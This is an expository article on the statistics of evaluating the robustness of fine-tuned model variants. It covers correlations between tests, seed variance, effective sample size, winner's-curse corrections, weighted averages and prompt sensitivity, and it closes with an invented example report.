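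For nearly every copy, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. Those classifiers formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ordinary accuracies but very different robustness scores. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such bands in some of their tasks.

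The range of ordinary accuracy within each copy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues widened it with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. The penalty adds up, over all pairs of layers i and j,

∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

where h is the fixed network's output for an image and ∇g(h) shows which parts of h most affect a layer's answer. A layer can lower its penalty by using features that the others ignore. With these extra classifiers, robustness first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell.

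Teney and colleagues attribute this to features that help on the training hospitals but mislead elsewhere. A classifier can gain its last bit of ordinary accuracy by relying more on these features. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

Most of the pattern on Camelyon17 came from the number of training passes, and the last layer's seed made little difference. This is a good reason not to choose when to stop training by ordinary accuracy alone, but it doesn't predict how twenty variants with equal training will rank. Teney and colleagues also count McCoy's BERT variants among earlier examples of inverse correlation. That seems wrong, because the variants varied widely on HANS at nearly equal MNLI accuracy, which is a lack of correlation, not a negative one.

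Errors in the training labels can also reverse the correlation between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this with handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour gave a weak clue to the label. The correlation was positive when few training examples were mislabelled and negative when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, it was negative for networks trained until they fitted every label and positive for those stopped earlier. A correlation measured with clean training data may therefore not hold with other training data, even on the same tests.

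### Predicting robustness from how often variants agree

Fitting the line normally takes labelled examples of the unfamiliar data. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), researchers tried to do without the labels for models fine-tuned from one base model. They relied on an earlier finding about networks trained from scratch. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two models give the same answer often follows the same line:

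probit(unfamiliar accuracy) = a × probit(ordinary accuracy) + b

probit(unfamiliar agreement) = a × probit(ordinary agreement) + b

Agreement needs no correct answers, so anyone with several models can estimate a and b from unlabelled data and use them to predict accuracy.

Predicting accuracy from agreement works only if the models disagree enough on unfamiliar data. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% but the variants still agree on nearly every answer, the predicted accuracy is far too high. The researchers compared three ways to make variants of one base model differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random 10% of the training data. Only random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the variants agreed almost as often on unfamiliar data as on ordinary data, so the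 agreement line was too close to y = x.

The paper doesn't explain why the last layer matters so much, but its random starting weights are a likely reason. If the rest of the network is fixed, gradient updates change the last layer only along feature directions that occur in the training data, and it keeps its starting weights in every other direction. Variants therefore respond identically to features that appear only in the unfamiliar data if they share those starting weights, and differently if they don't.

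The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, as a percentage of the true score, for one version of the method. The unfamiliar data is SNLI for models fine-tuned on MNLI, and the Amazon and Reddit tests for models fine-tuned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages.

| What differs between variants | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
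| Order of data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

This only appears to contradict the weak correlations across seeds, even though a fine-tuning seed also sets the last layer's starting weights. The researchers deliberately stopped the variants at different points, after up to 20 passes through the data for question answering and up to 10 for MNLI, to spread their ordinary accuracies evenly, which they describe as necessary for a meaningful correlation. D'Amour's 100 BERT variants were all trained for the same length of time and finished within one point of each other on MNLI. The line in the newer study therefore runs from barely trained variants to well-trained ones, while the team wants to compare variants at one end of it.

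The method is of little help with that comparison. Its simpler version uses the fitted line to convert each variant's ordinary accuracy into a prediction. Because the line slopes upwards, the predicted ranking is the same as the ranking by ordinary accuracy. The other version also uses the agreement between each pair of variants, so it can produce a different ranking, but its error on SNLI would be about 7 points for a variant with a true accuracy of 60%. Predictions with that much error could still be useful for judging whether the group as a whole will perform adequately on a new kind of data.

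The researchers also combined variants of several base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Although the base models had different pretraining data, all the variants followed one accuracy line in question answering and text classification. Image models with different pretraining often follow different lines. However, the language tests were mostly natural text from new sources, and a common line on those tests doesn't imply one on a test like HANS, which targets a particular shortcut. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, found that current methods fail on tests where a strong shortcut from training stops working for some groups of examples.

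### Does ability explain consistency?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked every question in 24 ways, with changes such as rewording, different worked examples or stray characters. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, all 24 times. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure, which seems to make separate robustness tests almost unnecessary.

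Much of that variance comes from the datasets. The analysis has 54 data points, one for each model on each dataset, and the tasks range from judging whether film reviews are positive, where every model scored at least 95%, to answering graduate-level science questions. A strong trend across that range shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks, but not necessarily that the better of two similar models on the same task is more consistent. On the film reviews, performance varied by only 2 points between models, while consistency varied by 13. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in performance, but the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller to 56%.

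When performance is very high, consistency must also be high. A model that is right 99% of the time across 24 versions of each question can make mistakes on at most 24% of the questions, so it must be consistent on at least 76%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that models were far more consistent than they would be if each of the 24 answers were right or wrong independently. But that baseline is easy to beat, because any model that does better on some questions than on others will exceed it.

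Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency depends mostly on how well a model has mastered the task, not on a general trait of the model. If that's right, a model's consistency on one task is a poor predictor of its consistency on a task it has mastered less well. They studied only changes that preserve a question's meaning, and they warn against extending the result to deliberate attacks or other kinds of robustness. HANS tests another kind of robustness, since it changes which answer is correct.

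Even for rewording, the relationship between accuracy and consistency isn't always positive. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the two among models with 16 to 150 billion weights and −0.51 among smaller ones, a reversal that pooling the two groups would hide.

### Six approaches on 18 tests of one skill

Tests can disagree even when the models being compared differ widely in ability. Sun and colleagues compared six approaches with very different average scores, from simple networks trained from scratch to the pretrained models BART and T5. They used 18 ways of splitting four datasets into training and test examples, most of them meant to test whether a model can recombine familiar parts. In the SCAN dataset, for instance, a model has to turn a command like "turn left after jump twice" into a list of actions.

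The researchers computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings for each pair of splits. The average was 0.22, which means that two splits put a given pair of approaches in the same order about 61% of the time. Repeating the same split with new seeds gave 0.76, or 88%, so instability between runs explains only a small part of the disagreement. Ten of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. With only six approaches to rank, about four pairs would exceed it even if all the rankings were random.

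The gap between the two pretrained models, T5 and BART, varied widely between tests. On a SCAN split that tests the command "jump" in new combinations, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. On the generalisation test of another dataset, COGS, T5 scored 82.9% and BART 78.6%.

Splits of human-written datasets agreed with one another much more (0.54) than splits of artificially generated ones did (0.22), and agreement between the two types was lowest (0.19). Sharing a source dataset also predicted agreement better than sharing a definition of the skill. Similarly, in the BERT results, two versions of the same test correlated strongly, but different tests of word overlap did not. Sun and colleagues trained models anew on each dataset, so their rankings don't apply directly to the team's finished variants.

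### How many independent models?

Public collections of models contain many closely related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists at least four variants of Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracies between 41% and 44%. Counting each variant as independent evidence makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) uses the idea of an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information about some quantity as the related ones do. For n models in equal families of m variants, the variance of their average score is

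(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single score and ρ is the share of it that lies between base models. Independent models would give σ²/n, so the effective number is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Forty variants, ten from each of four base models, have an effective number of 40/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 4.4, if 90% of the variance is between base models. Making 100 variants of each base model instead of ten would raise it only from 4.40 to 4.44. One variant from each of five base models would have an effective number of 5, and so would be more informative than all 400.

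With just four independent models, two unrelated tests can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.95 and 0.95. A strong correlation across the forty variants could therefore arise only because the same base model happened to score highest on both tests.

The effective number for a set of models varies between tests because ρ does. The shares estimated earlier for D'Amour's 100 BERT variants give an effective number of about 25 for average HANS accuracy and about 9 for average accuracy on misspelled sentences. The effective number also depends on the question. For estimating a within-base correlation, with each base model's average removed first, the forty variants provide nearly as much information as 36 independent cases. Similarly, the team's twenty variants provide plenty of information for choosing among them, but only one case for any claim about base models.

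### Measuring relatedness from a model's answers

Model families are easy to count only when developers disclose which model they started from. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses methods from genetics to reconstruct family trees of language models from their outputs. The resulting distances between models predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores, as one would expect if related models' scores aren't independent.

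Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity in another way and checked whether similar models make the same mistakes. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared every pair of models with a file compressor:

distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

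Here C(x) is the compressed size of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined. If the answers share many patterns, the second adds little to the compressed file and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters of each answer and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances predict. This removed most of the effect of length and of which characters occur, but kept similarities in how the answers are put together.

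They then ran the models on ten benchmarks unrelated to the prompts and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, beyond chance. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers. The average partial Spearman correlation was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122), adjusted for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. With two stronger measures of meaning, the average shrank to −0.128 and −0.106.

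The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects all 37. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models rather than pairs to get the interval for each benchmark.

The effect is modest but has some practical value. When five models vote on an answer, a mistake that three of them share becomes the group's answer. Groups chosen for large distances between their models gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

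Tieman and Markou didn't use the models' known ancestry, so their result can't show how much of the shared error comes from shared pretraining. Two models can also write alike because their developers fine-tuned them on similar data or gave them similar instructions. Models that tend to miss the same questions may still rank differently from one robustness test to another. For example, two variants could miss exactly the same questions on one test and tie, then differ by 20 points on the next.

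## What a single robustness score supports

Suppose a variant scores 70% on a robustness test. A team could use that score to support four different claims, and each can be wrong for a different reason.

| Claim | What could make it wrong | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| This variant does well on this test | A lucky draw of examples or answers | More examples, or more answers per example |
| This variant does well on other tests | Other tests may rank the variants differently | More tests |
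| Its fine-tuning method is better than another | A lucky fine-tuning seed | More fine-tuning seeds for both methods |
| Its base model is better than another | A lucky pretraining seed | More pretrainings of both |

Testing the variant on a million more examples of the same kind would show almost exactly how well it handles that kind of example, but would give no evidence about other tests, seeds or pretrainings.

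The claim about a single test is the cheapest to support. If the test has N independent examples and the variant's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/N]

At 70% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±2.8 points with 1,000 examples and ±0.9 with 10,000. If a language model answers with some randomness, its score also varies between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) scored nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to generate the answers. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on tests so small that one question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

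The claim about base models can refer to particular sets of weights or to the design or pretraining data behind them. A team choosing between two downloadable base models only needs to know which set of weights is the better starting point, and it can find out by fine-tuning each one several times. To claim that one design or pretraining dataset is better, the team needs several pretraining runs of each and a method, such as the Multi-Bootstrap, that treats each base model as one case.

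### More examples or more runs

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained on small grid-world maps, gives a formula for what each kind of repetition buys. With test examples in place of maps, the variance of a method's average score is

σ²_seed/S + σ²_interaction/(S × N) + σ²_repeat/(S × N × R) + σ²_example/N

S is the number of training seeds, N the number of examples and R the number of answers per example. The four variances come from real differences between seeds, examples that suit some seeds better than others, randomness in the answers, and differences in difficulty between examples. The last term cancels when two methods are compared on the same test.

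Suppose variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the two middle terms together add a standard deviation of 0.95 points on a test with 1,000 examples. The score of a single run then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Using ten times as many examples would lower it only to 1.5, while averaging five runs on the original 1,000 would lower it to 0.8.

Ginjala and colleagues saw this in their speech recognisers when they enlarged their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, adding many more from a group that had only 51. The sampling interval for their accent measure shrank to a ninth of its width, but the measure's standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) similarly reports that a single run's score had a standard deviation of 0.0142 with four answers per problem. Unlimited answers would have lowered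 it only to 0.0053, the part due to training.

### Putting two methods in the right order

Suppose method A's true average is 1 point higher than method B's, and seeds spread the scores of both with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one run of A and one run of B has a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12

A's true lead is therefore only 0.47 standard deviations, and if the scores follow a bell curve, B comes out ahead 32% of the time. Averaging five runs of each method divides the standard deviation by √5, to 0.95, and lowers B's chance of coming out ahead to 15%. It takes 13 runs of each to bring that chance below 5%.

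The same reasoning gives a threshold for comparing two single runs. If two methods are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. It lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations 95% of the time, so the threshold is

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

With σ at 1.5 points, changing only the seed will usually produce a difference of no more than 4.2 points between two runs. Medical researchers call this figure the repeatability coefficient. *The intra- and inter-day repeatability of corneal densitometry measurements*, for instance, uses it as the largest difference normally expected between two measurements of the same eye. The coefficient does not measure agreement with other tests. *Robotic tests for position sense and movement discrimination in the upper limb* applies it to two tests of arm sensation that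 were highly reproducible but uncorrelated in healthy people.

Ginjala and colleagues applied the threshold to their main measure of the ethnicity gap. The measure's standard deviation across seeds was 0.108, so two single runs must differ by more than 0.30 to pass the threshold. They warn that estimates based on six seeds are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Even if the scores follow a bell curve exactly, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

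The threshold protects against false alarms but misses many real improvements. If A's true lead were exactly 2.77σ, a comparison of single runs would exceed the threshold only half the time. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the number of seeds per method as

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

The largest effect in that study was 6.3 points and σ was about 4.4, so the researchers would have needed about 11 seeds per method to detect it, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They couldn't run that many in either case. Showing that a difference is real takes much more evidence than picking the likelier winner. For the 1-point lead in the example above, it would take 48 seeds per method, while 13 are usually enough to put the methods in the right order.

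A team has to estimate σ in its own setting. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on all the data with four different seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but with a fifth of the data the standard deviation across seeds was 1.59 points. The next step up in data added 2.9 points, which the paper treats as within seed noise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found standard deviations of up to about 4 points on standard language tasks. No seed did consistently better than the others, so a team can't avoid this variation by reusing a seed that scored well before.

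The threshold also holds only if the team chose the two runs before seeing their scores. Among twenty runs of a single method, the best and worst differ by about 3.7σ on average, well over the 2.77σ threshold.

### Choosing the best of twenty

If twenty variants' scores on test A follow a bell curve, the highest will lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If tests A and B have a correlation of r, a variant that is z standard deviations above average on A will, on average, be r × z above average on B. With r = 0.2, the winner on A can expect

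0.2 × 1.87 = 0.37

standard deviations on B. If B's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a gain of about half a point over a variant picked at random. Even this small gain assumes that the team hasn't trained some of the variants towards test A.

The winner's score on A is itself too high on average, because the highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck. The expected excess is

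(1 − reliability) × σ × κ

where κ is the expected lead of the best variant in standard deviations. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of 16. For the best of 20 on a test with a reliability of 0.5, half of the 1.87 would disappear on fresh examples.

Repeated selection on a small test makes this much worse. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping the best rewrite whenever it beat the current version. When they used the same 16 examples to compare versions in every round, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on held-out ones. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh examples removed the average bias in the reported gain, though any single estimate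 was still off by about 6 points.

A team without fresh examples can estimate the excess from the test it already has. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with scores for 173 models:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks, and record how much higher the winner scores there than on all 500.
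3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the results.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because luck matters less on the full set.

The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models in each resample, neither leader came first more than 31% of the time. They placed 13 models in a leading group whose order they couldn't determine from the test. To check the correction, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

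Variants of one base model benefit less from this kind of luck than unrelated models do, because they tend to get the same examples right. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how large a lead has to be when a developer has privately tested many variants and published only the best. Their example uses 27 variants, the number Meta reportedly tested before one release of Llama 4. Depending on how alike the 27 variants are, the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent attempts. Hidden selection isn't always the main problem, though. Yang and Chen also compared each of 394 models on one public leaderboard with the model ranked next to it, and 391 of the leads were too small to be statistically significant even assuming no hidden selection.

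### Averaging several tests into one score

If one test is a poor guide to the others, an obvious remedy is to report the average of several. The meaning of that average depends on why the tests belong together. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of measure. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes all the scores, as anxiety might cause a person's answers to questions about worry. In a formative measure, the scores make up the quantity, as income and education make up social status.

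A reflective average is useful because the trait adds up across tests while their separate quirks partly cancel. If k tests have equal variances and each pair has a correlation of r, the share of the average's variance that comes from the common trait is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If five tests correlate at 0.8, a shared trait accounts for 95% of the variance in their average score. At 0.1, a typical correlation in the BERT matrix, the share is 36%, and for unrelated tests it is zero. Calling an average of such weakly correlated tests a variant's "robustness" would be misleading, because most of its variance doesn't come from a single trait.

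A formative average doesn't require the tests to agree. If 60% of a company's incoming messages are ordinary, 30% have typing errors and 10% are in dialect, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the right weights for predicting a variant's overall accuracy on those messages. A company with a different mix of messages would need different weights and could rightly prefer a different variant.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, illustrate how much a robustness score depends on the weights given to its component tests. They stress-tested models that read both images and text on multiple-choice medical questions, and combined five of the tests into one score. For each test, they computed a fragility between 0 and 1, such as the drop in accuracy after a change, and subtracted it from 1. They then averaged the five results with equal weights. The table gives the scores calculated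 from their reported accuracies.

| Model | Image removed | Image essential but missing | Options reordered | Wrong options replaced | Image swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| o3 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

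GPT-4o has by far the highest average, although it is narrowly last when the image is simply removed. Its perfect score on questions that can't be answered without the image comes from frequent refusals, which may well be the right behaviour for a medical model. Its perfect score on swapped images is less impressive, because it had little accuracy to lose. In that test, the researchers replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-4o answered only 37% of the original questions correctly, and 42% after the swap. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 52%, which counts as fragile, but it still answered more of the altered questions correctly than GPT-4o. The test has only 40 questions, so even that comparison is uncertain.

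Small changes to the weights also change the order. With equal weights, o4-mini is ahead of o3, at 0.852 against 0.847. If the weight of the image-swap test rises from 20% to 25% and the other weights shrink equally, o3 leads by 0.842 to 0.840. Even with equal weights, the image-swap test has about five times as much effect on the ranking as the reordering test, because its scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, while scores on the reordering test range only from 0.94 to 1.00.

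Gu and colleagues recommend reporting results by the skills each benchmark requires, rather than averaging them across very different tasks. Their single robustness score is hard to reconcile with that advice, though they also report the results of each test.

In an equally weighted average, a test with a tenth as many examples as another contributes about ten times as much sampling variance. Yang and Chen averaged scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and found that GSM8K supplied about 91% of the sampling variance. A team that adds a tiny test to its average could rank its variants mostly by luck on that test.

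One safeguard is to recompute the ranking with other reasonable weights. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, tested three alternatives to its chosen weights, and the order of the models stayed the same. But decisions about what to include in the average can matter more than the weights. The order of the models ranked second to fourth depended on whether the average included sessions in which the main behaviour couldn't be measured, and one model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 when those sessions were left out.

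### Changing only the prompt

A ranking can change even when the questions keep the same meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of standard benchmarks in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks, or rewording the question. An automated check of 2,400 examples with the riskiest changes found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. The paper then ranked six open models, three Qwen and three Llama, before and after each change, and found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

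Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt had one of the largest effects. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model normally averaged 78.5% and the 4-billion-parameter one 75.7%. With the quotation marks, they averaged 62.0% and 68.5%, so the smaller model scored higher. A team that tested only one format would have picked a different model from a team that tested only the other.

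The 63% figure counts any change in the order, including a swap between two models that were almost tied. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompts, the average correlation between the rankings before and after a change was 0.80 to 0.91 for most changes, equivalent to a few such swaps. It fell to 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from randomness in the answers. Still, for a team whose variants differ by a point or two, a few swaps between neighbours could easily change the winner.

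This also affects the claim that a variant does well on a particular test. If users will phrase their requests in many ways, a score from one wording covers only some of those phrasings, so the team should sample wordings as well as questions.

### When one test is enough

A single test can be enough if its examples come from the setting where the team will use the variant. For example, a company that wants to sort customers' messages can label a few thousand real ones and score its variants on them. It only needs to know how each variant does on this test, so it doesn't matter whether the scores agree with those on HANS or ImageNet-C.

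A small matched test made of real inputs can be more useful for choosing a model than a very large public test. Choosing the best of twenty variants on a matched test with a reliability of 0.5 gives an expected gain of √0.5 × 1.87, or 1.3 standard deviations of true performance in use. Choosing on a perfectly reliable benchmark that correlates at 0.2 with performance in use gives only 0.37 standard deviations.

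Of two tests on the same subject, one may suit a particular use much better than the other. Gu and colleagues compared image-based medical questions from two journals. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 13.3 points on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but by only 3.7 points on questions from *JAMA*, many of which a model can answer from the text alone. The *JAMA* questions would be a poor test for a hospital that wants a model to read scans.

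A matched test is no longer enough when the use changes, for example when the company starts selling in another country. It is also weak evidence about rare but serious failures. If one message in 5,000 describes a medical emergency, a random sample of 2,000 will probably contain none, so the team needs a separate test for emergencies.

### What to report

A reader can judge most claims about a variant's robustness if the team reports:

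- how many variants it trained, how it chose this one, and the score on examples that played no part in the choice;
- the score on each test separately, with the number of examples and an interval, before any average;
- the weights behind any average, and whether other reasonable weights or prompt wordings change the ranking;
- the number of fine-tuning seeds per method and the standard deviation across them;
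- the base model, and the number of pretrainings behind any claim about it.

Here is what such a report might look like for an invented variant that sorts customer emails by topic. The company is mainly concerned with emails about a new product, which the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

> We fine-tuned one base model with 20 seeds and chose variant 14 because it had the highest score, 68.0%, on 2,000 emails about the new product. On another 2,000 such emails, which we did not use to choose it, it scored 66.9% (95% interval 64.8% to 69.0%). The average for all 20 variants was 63.5%. With two other wordings of the prompt, variant 14 scored 66.1% and 64.8%. It was about average on our other tests, scoring 78.2% on emails with typing errors (average 78.0%) and 81.1% on emails from a new country (average 81.3%). Across the 20 variants, scores on the new-product and typing-error tests have a correlation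 of 0.20 (interval −0.27 to 0.59). On the new-product emails, our new fine-tuning method (20 seeds) averaged 1.2 points more than the old one (five seeds), with an interval of −1.3 to 3.7, so we do not claim that the new method is better. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.4 points for both methods. We used only one base model and make no claim about how it compares with others.

The company can expect variant 14 to get about 67% of the new-product emails right, not 68%. The formula for the winner's excess predicts this drop of 1.1 points if the first set of emails had a reliability of 0.75. For emails with typing errors, the company has no good reason to prefer variant 14 to the other 19 variants.
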